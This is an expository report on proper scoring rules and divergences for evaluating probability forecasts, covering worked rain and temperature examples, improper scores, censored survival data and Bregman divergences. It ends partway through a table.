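# Proper scoring rules and divergence measures for evaluating probability forecasts

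## What does it mean to score a probability forecast?

A scoring rule is a function that turns a probability forecast and the outcome that followed into a single number. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists use scoring rules to compare forecasters, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. Public forecasting tournaments also depend on them. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, list the platforms Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, which grade their users with two different rules. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by announcing a probability other than the one they believe. Some measures that look natural fail this requirement, and so can divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are.

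### A forecast, a record and a score

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and reports that probability, but the day turns out dry. The forecast was not wrong, since it left a 40% chance of no rain, and rain would not have proved it right either. A single outcome can contradict only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. *The Duality of Entropy/Extropy, and Completion of the Kullback Information Complex* goes further, arguing that a probability distribution cannot be "wrong" because it is a precise statement of someone's uncertain opinion, though its quality can still be judged against what happens.

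Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, consider it difficult, if not impossible, to usefully evaluate a single probability forecast. The usual procedure is to collect many forecasts with their outcomes, score each pair, and average the scores.

In general a forecast is a probability distribution over everything that might happen. For a yes-or-no event it shrinks to one number, p, the stated chance that the event occurs. The outcome x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and the scoring rule assigns a penalty S(p, x). If the event really has probability q, the *expected score* of the forecast p is

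S(p, q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0),

which is the average penalty over a long run of such cases. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and every q,

so that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when p = q, in which case every other forecast does worse.

Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call the phrase "true probability" misleading because q in this formula stands for a particular forecaster's belief, and two forecasters may hold different beliefs about the same day. Bröcker and Smith do without a true distribution altogether. The definition works under either reading because the inequality must hold for every q.

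In this report, a lower score is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards that a forecaster tries to maximise, whereas most later work, according to Waghmare and Ziegel, treats them as penalties. Multiplying every score by −1 converts one convention into the other. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not affect whether it is proper.

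### The forecaster who believes 60%

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work through a case that shows how easily a sensible-looking score goes wrong. The forecaster's real belief is 60%. Suppose first that the penalty is the absolute error, the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome. An honest 60% costs 0.4 if it rains and 0.6 if it does not, so the expected penalty is

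0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Now suppose the forecaster announces 65% without believing it. The expected penalty becomes

0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.47.

The false forecast does better, but squared error reverses the result. The honest forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while the false forecast of 65% has one of 0.6 × 0.1225 + 0.4 × 0.4225 = 0.2425. Repeating the calculation for other forecasts shows which one each penalty favors.

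| Announced chance of rain | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% (honest) | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 65% | 0.47 | 0.2425 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a forecaster believes the chance is 60% and reports p, the expected absolute error is 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that under this score, anyone who believes the chance is above one half does best by saying 100%, and anyone who believes it is below one half does best by saying 0%. Squared error, called the *Brier score* for a yes-or-no event, has its lowest expected value when forecasters report what they believe, and Predd and colleagues note that this holds for any belief. Whether a score rewards honest reporting in general depends on its shape ("Which scores are proper, and how can one tell?").

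Propriety concerns expected scores, so the worse forecaster can still score better over a short record. Under squared error, reporting 65% instead of an honest 60% worsens the expected score by only 0.0025 a day. If rain has a 60% chance on each of 100 independent days, it will rain on 63 or more of them about three times in ten, and the 65% forecaster will then finish with the better total. The expected gap between the two forecasters' totals reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 1,500 such days.

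A score can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose a temperature forecast is scored by the squared distance between the observed temperature and the *mean* of the forecast distribution. Bröcker and Smith show that this score is proper, because no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the correct mean gets the same expected score. If the temperature is equally likely to be 10 or 20 degrees, a forecast that puts all its probability on 15 scores as well on average as the true distribution, even though it gives no probability to 10 or 20.

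### Calibration and sharpness

An average score is a single number that reflects two qualities of a set of forecasts. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on 60% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 60% chance of rain. Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for rain means how close they come to 0% or 100%. It depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery's stated goal for forecasting is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

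The two can come apart, as some early data from the US Weather Bureau illustrate. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out ten forecasts of rain or no rain, on a series of occasions when rain fell three times. Someone with no ability to tell one occasion from another would do best to say 30% every time. That forecast is perfectly calibrated over the ten occasions and not sharp at all, and it scores 0.42. The actual forecasts, which varied from case to case, scored 0.19. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so these numbers run from 0 to 2 and are twice the size of those in the table above.)

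Forecasts that are sharp but not calibrated are overconfident. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, Brier found that rain fell on only half of the occasions when the forecasters had put its chance at 80% or more. The forecasts did carry information, since rain fell on just 7% of the occasions when the stated chance was below 20%. Brier advised the forecasters to adjust their scale.

### Scoring outcomes or comparing distributions

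There are two ways to compare probability forecasts with outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on seven of them. One can score each day separately and average the scores. With squared error, each of the seven rainy days scores 0.16 and each of the three dry days scores 0.36, for a mean of 0.22. One can also pool the outcomes first, then score the forecast by some measure of the distance between the observed frequencies (70% rain, 30% dry) and the forecast distribution (60% rain, 40% dry). For example, the squared difference between 0.7 and 0.6 is 0.01.

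A *divergence* measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero when they are the same. Many divergences are not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions may change the value. Climate scientists use divergences because they are interested in the whole distribution of a model's output. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) ranked simulations from fifteen climate models by comparing the distribution of temperature extremes in each with the distribution in re-analysis data, a reconstruction of past weather.

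Observed frequencies are only a sample, though, so the problem of honesty returns. Ten days with a true 60% chance of rain will often produce five wet days, or eight. Even a divergence that works well between two known distributions can be smaller, on average over all possible samples, for a wrong forecast than for the right one. In the running case, suppose the divergence is the absolute difference between the forecast chance and the observed frequency, and the record is one day long. The observed frequency is then either 0 or 1, so the divergence is just the absolute error, and its expected value is 0.47 for the false 65% forecast and 0.48 for the honest 60%. Longer records weaken the effect but don't necessarily remove it. Jensen-Shannon divergence, a popular symmetric measure, has a related fault ("Why can Jensen-Shannon divergence reward overconfident forecasts?").

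Thorarinsdottir and colleagues apply the propriety requirement for scores to divergences as well. If the observations come from a distribution G, no other forecast should have a smaller expected divergence from the observed frequencies than G.

### Forecasters with incentives, and models without them

The oldest argument for proper scores is that they give forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs. Jolliffe and Stephenson say that forecasters *hedge* when they issue a probability that differs from their belief, and hedging can improve their expected score whenever the scoring rule is improper. Brier saw this problem in weather services. He observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather, so forecasters who know how they will be graded may choose the forecast they expect to score best. The public then receives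 probabilities that the forecasters do not believe. Under absolute error, the forecaster in the running case would announce certain rain on every day with a 60% chance, and the forecasts would no longer distinguish a likely shower from a sure one.

Bröcker and Smith argue that propriety matters even when only computer models are being compared, although a model has no motive to misreport its probabilities. If a score is improper, there are distributions p and q for which the score ranks p above q even though the outcomes come from q. Anyone who chooses between models by that score in such a case will, on average, pick the wrong one even when the right one is among the candidates.

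One of their examples is a score that measures how far a temperature forecast is spread around the observed value. It equals the squared distance from the forecast's mean to the observation, plus the square of the forecast's standard deviation. If the true distribution has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, forecasting that distribution gives an expected score of 9 + 9 = 18. A forecast with the same mean and almost no spread has an expected score of about 9, so the overconfident forecast gets about half the penalty of the correct one.

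The choice of score matters even more in training, because a fitting procedure searches for whatever lowers the score. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the general method as choosing the model's parameters to minimize the average score over the data. Maximum likelihood, the classical fitting method for statistical models, is the special case that uses the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Suppose the data are a large number of days on which rain had a 60% chance, and the model has one parameter, its stated chance of rain. Training on squared error leads the model to state 60%, while training on absolute error leads it to state 100%, and more data makes the 100% result more certain.

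The same holds when the chance of rain varies with the pressure, the season or any other input to the model. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a score is strictly proper exactly when, in every such situation, only the model that gives the correct probability for each set of conditions has the lowest expected score. This guarantees that the true model ranks first, but it doesn't settle the order of the imperfect ones, which two proper scores can rank differently even with unlimited data.

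The same inequality thus explains why a strictly proper score rewards both honesty and accuracy, and the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an exercise on each. In one, Alice believes the correct probability and Babur believes a different one. Both report what they believe, and Alice does better in the long run under the same strictly proper score. In the other, Babur is tempted to report a probability he doesn't believe, which can only worsen his expected score.

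### Where the idea came from

Weather forecasters were giving percentage chances of rain by 1920, and people had long argued bitterly over how to grade such forecasts by the time Brier proposed his score. He wanted a verification scheme that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He showed that someone who must give the same forecast every time does best by forecasting the actual frequency of each outcome, and he argued that forecasters who used only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would fool nobody but themselves. The Weather Bureau had already tried the score on six-hour precipitation forecasts. Brier thought some of the early criticism came from disillusionment at finding how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

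The statistician I. J. Good came to the subject through the theory of rational decisions. In a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, published in 1952 and reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*, he suggested using the logarithmic score to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% has an expected score of 0.673 if they report 60% and 0.678 if they report 65%. Bröcker and Smith report that Good proposed tying the UK Met Office's funding to this score.

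Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the set-up as paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The payment had to get him to report his actual subjective probabilities and to carry out the same experiments his client would have chosen to pay for. The solution to the second problem amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business, with a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy added that Gleason had found an error affecting the case of just two possible weathers.

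Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, who apparently coined it. The general idea is older, and they date it at least as far back as Good.

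## Which scores are proper, and how can one tell?

A score for a yes/no event consists of two penalty functions, one for when the event happens and one for when it does not. Three strictly proper ones recur in the literature: the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the *spherical score*, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to psychology. For a stated chance p, they are:

| Score | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
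|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Logarithmic | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |
| Spherical | −p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) | −(1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) |

The spherical penalty runs from −1 at best to 0 at worst. A forecast over several outcomes gives each outcome j a probability pⱼ. If outcome i happens, the three scores become

- Brier: (1 − pᵢ)² plus the sum of pⱼ² over all the other outcomes,
- logarithmic: −ln pᵢ,
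- spherical: −pᵢ / √(sum of pⱼ² over all outcomes).

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose one forecaster gives rain 50% and snow 50%, a second gives rain 50%, snow 25% and dry weather 25%, and it rains. Both get a logarithmic score of 0.69. The Brier score is 0.5 for the first and 0.375 for the second, because the second split the remaining 50% between two wrong outcomes.

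### Checking a score by calculus

If the event has probability q and the forecaster announces p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is

−2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q).

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to p is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the penalty falls until p reaches q and then rises. Its only minimum is at the honest forecast, p = q, whatever q is, so the score is strictly proper.

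The expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with derivative

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on whether p is above or below q. Announcing exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite expected penalty unless the event is impossible or certain, respectively. For the spherical score, the derivative is (p − q) / (p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2). All three derivatives are p − q times a positive factor, which determines how heavily the score counts errors in different parts of the scale ("How is the family of proper scores organised?").

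The same test shows that the *linear score*, which is minus the probability given to what happened, is improper. For a yes/no event it equals the absolute error minus 1, so it also pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%. The derivative of its expected value, −qp − (1 − q)(1 − p), with respect to p is 1 − 2q. This doesn't depend on p, so the expected penalty has no low point between 0% and 100%.

### Reading a score off a curve

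Calculus can be used to check whether a particular score is proper, but there is also a theorem that describes all proper scores. Border reports in *Convexity and incentive design* that McCarthy more or less stated the theorem in 1956, without proof, and that Hendrickson and Buehler fully proved it in 1971. Savage also gave a version in 1971 for forecasts over a finite list of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the result to outcomes of any kind.

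For a yes/no event, the theorem can be stated using a graph with the true chance q on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected score on the vertical axis. For each announced probability p, the expected score, q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0), is a straight line in q that runs from S(p, 0) at q = 0 to S(p, 1) at q = 1. For example, announcing 60% under the Brier score gives a line from 0.36 down to 0.16.

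Plotting the expected score of the honest forecast, H(q) = S(q, q), against q gives a curve called the *entropy* of the score. For the Brier score it is q(1 − q), which rises from 0 at q = 0 to 0.25 at q = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at q = 1.

If the score is proper, no announcement can do better than the honest one at any q, so no line passes below the curve. The 60% line meets the curve at q = 0.6, where 60% is the honest forecast. It doesn't cross the curve there, so if the curve is smooth, the line is a tangent. The curve must also be *concave* (it never bends upwards), because at each q it is the lowest of the straight lines. *Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (2025) gives the same argument with rewards instead of penalties, which makes the curve convex.

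The argument also runs in the other direction. Take any concave curve H, draw its tangent at p, and read off the heights at which the tangent meets the two edges:

S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p) · H′(p),

S(p, 0) = H(p) − p · H′(p),

where H′ is the slope. A tangent to a concave curve never goes below it, so the score is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at a single point and the score is strictly proper. The Brier arch at 0.6 has height 0.24 and slope −0.2, so its tangent reaches 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the right and 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 on the left, as it should. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem is that every proper score arises this way, provided it takes finite values. The one exception they allow is an infinite penalty for an outcome that the forecast called impossible.

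One can therefore invent a proper score by drawing an arch. Take H(q) = q − q³, which is concave between 0 and 1 and peaks at about 58% instead of 50%. Its slope is 1 − 3q², and the formulas give

S(p, 1) = 1 − 3p² + 2p³,

S(p, 0) = 2p³.

It would be hard to guess that these two polynomials together form a proper score. A forecaster who believes 60% has an expected penalty of 0.384 for announcing 60%, 0.389 for 65% and 0.388 for 55%. The score is also asymmetric. Announcing 90% when the true probability is 85% adds 0.0066 to the expected penalty, but announcing 15% when it is 10% adds only 0.0010. The Brier score adds 0.0025 in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery cite Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric scores do not always reward skill appropriately. To get an asymmetric score, one starts from an asymmetric curve.

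With more than two outcomes the curve becomes a surface and the tangent line a tangent plane:

S(p, i) = H(p) + H′ᵢ(p) − (sum of pⱼ · H′ⱼ(p) over all outcomes),

where H′ⱼ is the slope of H in the direction of pⱼ. If H is Shannon's entropy, minus the sum of pⱼ ln pⱼ, the terms cancel to leave −ln pᵢ, the logarithmic score.

A concave honest curve does not guarantee that a score is proper. The linear score's honest curve, −q² − (1 − q)², is concave, but the score's lines cross it when they should only touch it. If the true chance is 55%, an honest forecaster has an expected linear score of −0.505, while one who announces 60% has −0.510, which is better because lower scores are better.

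The *zero-one score* gives a penalty of 0 if the outcome that the forecast called most likely happens and 1 if it does not (one half for a 50% forecast of a yes/no event). It measures how often the forecaster's best guess was right, which meteorologists call the success rate. Its entropy curve, the smaller of q and 1 − q, is a tent with two straight sides. The tangent at 60% runs along the entire right-hand side, so it is also the tangent at 51% and 99%. Someone who believes 60% therefore expects a penalty of 0.4 from any announcement above one half. This makes the zero-one score proper but not strictly proper, and a careful forecaster gets the same score as a reckless one who leans the same way. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, give the extreme case of a penalty that is always 42, which is also proper and has a flat entropy curve.

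Border points out that all of this assumes forecasters care only about their expected score. Forecasters who are paid by the score and dislike risk may prefer to report a probability other than the one they believe. If their attitude to risk is known, paying amounts whose *utility* follows the proper score restores the incentive to report honestly.

### Scores for numerical outcomes

Temperatures, prices and waiting times can take any value in a range, so a forecast is a distribution over that range. The logarithmic score becomes −ln f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density and y the observed value. This score requires a density, and it can be misleading when data that seem continuous are actually discrete. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which the outcomes took only certain values, so contestants could improve their scores by placing very tall, thin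 spikes of density on those values.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) avoids densities. Write F(x) for the forecast chance that the outcome is at most x. At each threshold x the forecast is then a yes/no forecast, which the Brier score can grade, and the CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the observed value is at most x and 0 otherwise. No forecast can beat the truth at any threshold, so none can beat it in the sum. The score is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean. An equivalent formula is

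CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

in which X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the observation, and the second gives credit for the forecast's own spread.

The earlier example of a temperature that is equally likely to be 10 or 20 degrees shows why strictness matters. Scoring only the forecast mean could not distinguish the true distribution from a single-valued forecast of 15. Under the CRPS, the true distribution scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 whichever value occurs, and the single-valued forecast scores 5. The CRPS of a single-valued forecast is its absolute error, in the same units as the observation, so the CRPS can compare a probability forecast with an ordinary one. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular score for numerical variables in meteorology.

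Often a forecaster gives only part of a distribution. Suppose the forecaster quotes a value r as the α-*quantile*, the value that the outcome has probability α of not exceeding. The *quantile score* is

α(y − r) if y is above r, and (1 − α)(r − y) otherwise.

Raising r slightly increases the penalty at a rate of 1 − α when the outcome y is at or below r, and reduces it at a rate of α when y is above r. The expected penalty therefore has slope P(y ≤ r) − α, which is zero exactly when r is the true α-quantile. With α = ½ the score is half the absolute error, so absolute error is a sound way to grade a forecast of the median, though a bad way to grade a probability.

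Two quantiles make a prediction interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the *interval score* is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome missed the interval).

For a 90% interval, the interval score penalizes each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval as much as 20 units of width. Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on 100,000 simulated forecasts of a process whose variability changes from step to step, using three kinds of 95% interval. All three contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The interval built from the true quantiles at each step had an average width of 4.00 and the best score, 9.55. An interval that ignored the changing conditions had an average width of 5.45 and scored 16.09. The narrowest, with an average width of 3.79, came from a recipe that shrinks the interval to a single point when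 the uncertainty is greatest, and it scored 10.64. Judging by coverage and average width alone would have favored this recipe over the true quantiles.

### Intuitive scores that fail

The linear score is improper for numerical outcomes, although it looks even more natural there, since it rewards a forecast for the density it placed on what happened. Gneiting and Raftery give an example in which the outcome follows a standard normal distribution. The honest forecast has an expected linear score of −0.28. A forecast that spreads all its probability evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 gets a better score, −0.38, although 62% of outcomes fall outside that range. The score therefore rewards forecasters for concentrating probability near the peak of what they believe. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under some regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that depends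 solely on the density at the observed value.

The quadratic score, the Brier score's counterpart for densities, corrects the linear score by adding a penalty for concentration. It equals ∫ f(x)² dx − 2f(y). The integral is large for a sharply peaked forecast, which cancels the advantage of overstating the peak. The spherical score instead divides the linear score by the square root of the same integral.

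In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products whose lifetime in months is the sum of three random parts. Two of their forecasters know the first two parts exactly. One uses the correct distribution for the third part, while the other uses a distribution with half the true mean. The correct forecaster scores better by 0.495 to 0.576 under the CRPS and by 0.992 to 1.290 under the logarithmic score. Under the linear score, the mistaken forecaster scores better by 0.502 to 0.670, a statistically significant difference with 10,000 cases.

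Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed a *probability score* for weather forecasts in 1999. The score is the probability that the forecast gave to a small window around the observed value. The window makes the score easy to explain and removes the need for a density, but forecasters still have an incentive to overstate the peak, so the score is improper.

The *predictive model choice criterion*, which Laud and Ibrahim introduced in 1995 and Gelfand and Ghosh developed in 1998, sums the squared errors of a model's predictions and the variances the model predicts. For a single case, this is the improper score from Bröcker and Smith's temperature example, in which shrinking the forecast's spread almost to zero halved the penalty.

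A proper score can use the same two quantities. The Dawid-Sebastiani score divides the squared error by the predicted variance and adds 2 ln σ, where σ is the predicted standard deviation. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the forecasting software package scoringrules, lists it among the package's scores. If the true standard deviation is s and the forecast has the right mean, the expected score is s²/σ² + 2 ln σ, which is lowest at σ = s. With a true standard deviation of 3 degrees, the expected score is 3.20 for a forecast of 3, 3.83 for a forecast of 6 and 9 for a forecast of 1. The score is not strictly proper, because different forecasts with the same mean and standard deviation get the same score.

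### A test on real pressure forecasts

Gneiting and Raftery used forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest of North America to check how much these faults matter in practice. For each forecast, the University of Washington ran a weather model five times, starting each run from a different weather centre's estimate of the current atmosphere. Such a set of runs is called an *ensemble*, and the spread among its members indicates the uncertainty. The data covered January to June 2000 and contained 16,015 records, each with five 48-hour forecasts and the pressure later observed.

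The ensemble was overconfident. The typical (root-mean-square) error of its average forecast was 3.30 millibars, 1.55 times the typical spread of 2.13 among its members. To correct this, Gneiting and Raftery replaced each ensemble with a normal distribution centered on the ensemble average, with a standard deviation r times the ensemble's own. For each score, they then found the r that gave the best average score over all the records. With a sensible score, this r should be above 1, perhaps near 1.55.

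| Score | Proper? | Multiplier chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | yes | 2.41 |
| Quadratic | yes | 2.18 |
| Spherical | yes | 1.84 |
| CRPS | yes | 1.62 |
| Linear | no | 0.05 |
| Probability (within 1 millibar) | no | 0.02 |

The improper scores made an already overconfident ensemble far more overconfident. A multiplier of 0.05 shrinks a typical spread of 2.13 millibars to about 0.1, although the forecasts were typically off by more than 3. If the errors are normal with standard deviation s, a normal forecast with standard deviation σ gives the outcome an average density of 1/√(2π(s² + σ²)). This density increases as σ shrinks to 0, so a larger sample would not have helped.

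The proper scores agree on the direction of the correction but not on its size. They need to agree only when the true distribution is among the candidates ("Which proper score should one use when they disagree?"), and no single multiplier makes every normal distribution correct. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the high r obtained with the logarithmic score to cases in which the five members agreed almost exactly. The predicted spread was then tiny, and the logarithmic score penalises an outcome far outside it very heavily unless r is large. They found the CRPS less sensitive to such cases.

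Optimizing the interval score gave multipliers of 1.56 for 50% intervals and 1.72 for 90% intervals. Achieving nominal coverage required larger multipliers, 1.78 and 2.11 respectively. The study covers only one variable in one region over six months, so the exact multipliers are of local interest, but the calculation above applies whenever someone uses the linear score to tune a spread.

### Survival times, where the outcome is partly hidden

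Survival analysis forecasts the time until an event such as a death, a machine failure or a customer's departure, but some of these times are never observed. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the researchers know only that the death comes after that date, and the outcome is called *right-censored*. Ordinary scores require the actual time, so researchers have adapted them to censored data, but several of the adaptations are improper.

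In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) built, for each measure in common use, a false distribution that scored better than the true one.

| Measure | True distribution | False distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent concordance (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.749 |
| Brier score at one time point | 0.220 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Brier score | 0.032 | 0.031 |
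| Survival-CRPS | 3.884 | 1.646 |

*Concordance* is the share of comparable pairs in which the model gave the lower survival chance to the person whose event came first. It measures only ranking, so a model can score well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. The full title of *Position* (2025) includes a call to stop chasing the C-index, another concordance measure.

The survival-CRPS fails for a simpler reason. If someone leaves the study at time c, it penalises only the probability the forecast gave to an event before c. If researchers observe the event, it also penalises the probability given to later times. Suppose everyone who hasn't had the event by time c leaves the study then. No record would penalise a forecast for giving probability 1 to the event happening by c, and Rindt and colleagues note that the best-scoring forecast does so even if half the patients would survive.

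The Brier score can become improper when it is weighted to account for people who leave a study early. Graf and colleagues adapted it in 1999 by dropping people who left before the time in question and giving extra weight to those who remained, based on the estimated chance of still being under observation. Analysts usually estimate this chance with one curve for everybody. If sicker patients leave earlier, the curve is wrong for both the sick and the healthy, and the weighted score can favour a false forecast. Rindt and colleagues find the score proper when leaving doesn't depend on the patient's characteristics and the weights are exact. Analysts could estimate separate weights for each kind of patient, but evaluating one model would then depend on a second model that also needs evaluating.

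The censored logarithmic score is proper if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the time of leaving is unrelated to the time of the event. The score is −ln f(t) for an event observed at t and −ln S(c) for a person who left at c, where f is the forecast density and S(c) is the forecast chance of surviving beyond c. For a fixed c, this is an ordinary logarithmic score for a forecast that combines all times after c into one outcome, "later than c". No forecast therefore has a lower expected score than the true distribution for any given c, and the same holds when the score is averaged over leaving times.

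Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, building on earlier work by de Punder and colleagues. They censor the forecast in the same way as the data and then apply any proper score. If researchers do not know when a person with an observed event would otherwise have left the study, the score averages over the possible leaving times. This gives valid versions of the CRPS, Brier, quantile and other scores. In their experiments, these scores ranked the true forecast first under several patterns of censoring, while scores that recompute their weights from the forecast being evaluated sometimes reversed the order. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) had proved four such extended scores proper only under certain conditions. Jonkers and colleagues explain that the weights must come from the correct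 distribution of event times, which is what the forecast is meant to estimate.

Taggart and colleagues, at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, treat the simpler case in which every record stops at the same horizon, as when a flood forecast runs for seven days. In their simulation of product lifetimes, scoring only the roughly 21% of products that have failed after four months makes the CRPS favour the forecaster who expects failures too early, with 0.237 against 0.315 for the correct forecaster. Scoring all products, with the CRPS integrated only up to a six-month horizon, restores the right order, with 0.232 for the correct forecaster and 0.275 for the other. They also prove that quantile forecasts can still have a strictly valid score at a fixed horizon, but forecasts of the *mean* time cannot, because the mean depends on what happens after the records stop.

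No score can distinguish two forecasts that differ only after the last possible observation. Zobolas and colleagues show that three scores used in survival research, the weighted Brier score, its integrated form and the censored logarithmic score, are strictly proper if everyone eventually has the event and censoring is independent of the event time. If some people are still event-free when the study closes, the scores can become improper. The Brier score at a fixed time then favours forecasts that understate survival, and the bias grows at later times and with heavier censoring. They include the censored logarithmic score among those that can become improper, although it behaved like a strictly proper score in their simulations. They recommend test sets of at least 50 to 100 people and suggest ending the integrated Brier score at, for example, the 80th percentile of follow-up. With those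 precautions, they consider earlier benchmarks that used the integrated score largely trustworthy.

All these repairs assume that censoring is unrelated to the event time, at least among similar people. This assumption fails when patients leave a trial because they are getting worse, and the records cannot show this because different kinds of dependence can produce identical data. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026) notes that few studies have addressed evaluation when censoring is dependent. A "dependent" Brier score, proposed in 2026, requires the analyst to specify how the event and censoring times are related, which the data generally cannot determine.

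## How do divergences relate to proper scores?

In the ten-day rain record from the first section, a constant 60% forecast had a mean Brier score of 0.22, and its squared distance from the observed frequency of 70% was 0.01. A constant 70% forecast would have scored 0.21, the lowest mean any constant forecast could get. The 60% forecast scored 0.01 worse, which is exactly the squared distance. Every proper score has a matching divergence of this kind, but many popular divergences don't match any proper score.

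### From a score to a divergence

The *score divergence* is the expected score of the forecast minus the expected score of the true distribution:

d(p, q) = S(p, q) − S(q, q).

If the score is proper, the divergence is never negative, and if the score is strictly proper, the divergence is zero only when p = q. The subtracted term, the entropy H(q), doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected score and the divergence rank forecasts in the same order. On a graph of the entropy, the divergence is the vertical gap at q between the curve and its tangent at p. Mathematicians call this gap a *Bregman divergence*, and *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence* (Ovcharov, 2018) develops the two notions as one concept.

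The subtracted entropy has to be that of the true distribution. Subtracting the forecast's own entropy instead would give the 60% forecast 0.22 − 0.24 = −0.02 on the rain record, and a measure of distance cannot be negative. Lad and Sanfilippo (2018), in *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions*, show that for an extended logarithmic score this other subtraction can give a positive or negative result.

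For the Brier score of a yes/no event, the score divergence is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

With several outcomes it is the sum of (pⱼ − qⱼ)², the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities. For the logarithmic score, it is

−(sum of qⱼ ln pⱼ) + (sum of qⱼ ln qⱼ) = sum of qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ),

which is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL).

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so its divergence adds up Brier divergences. If F(x) is the forecast chance that the outcome is at most x and G(x) is the true chance, the divergence is

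∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx,

the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative curves. Take the temperature that is equally likely to be 10 or 20 degrees, and a forecast of exactly 15. Between 10 and 20 degrees the true curve stands at one half and the forecast's curve at 0 or 1, so the squared gap is 0.25 over a stretch of 10 degrees. The area is 2.5, which matches the difference between the scores of 5 and 2.5 found earlier.

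The table gives three score divergences for a yes/no event. For the spherical score, the forecast is represented as an arrow with coordinates (p, 1 − p) and the truth as an arrow with coordinates (q, 1 − q).

| Score | Score divergence | 60% announced, 70% true | 70% announced, 60% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (p − q)² | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Logarithmic | q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) | 0.0216 | 0.0226 |
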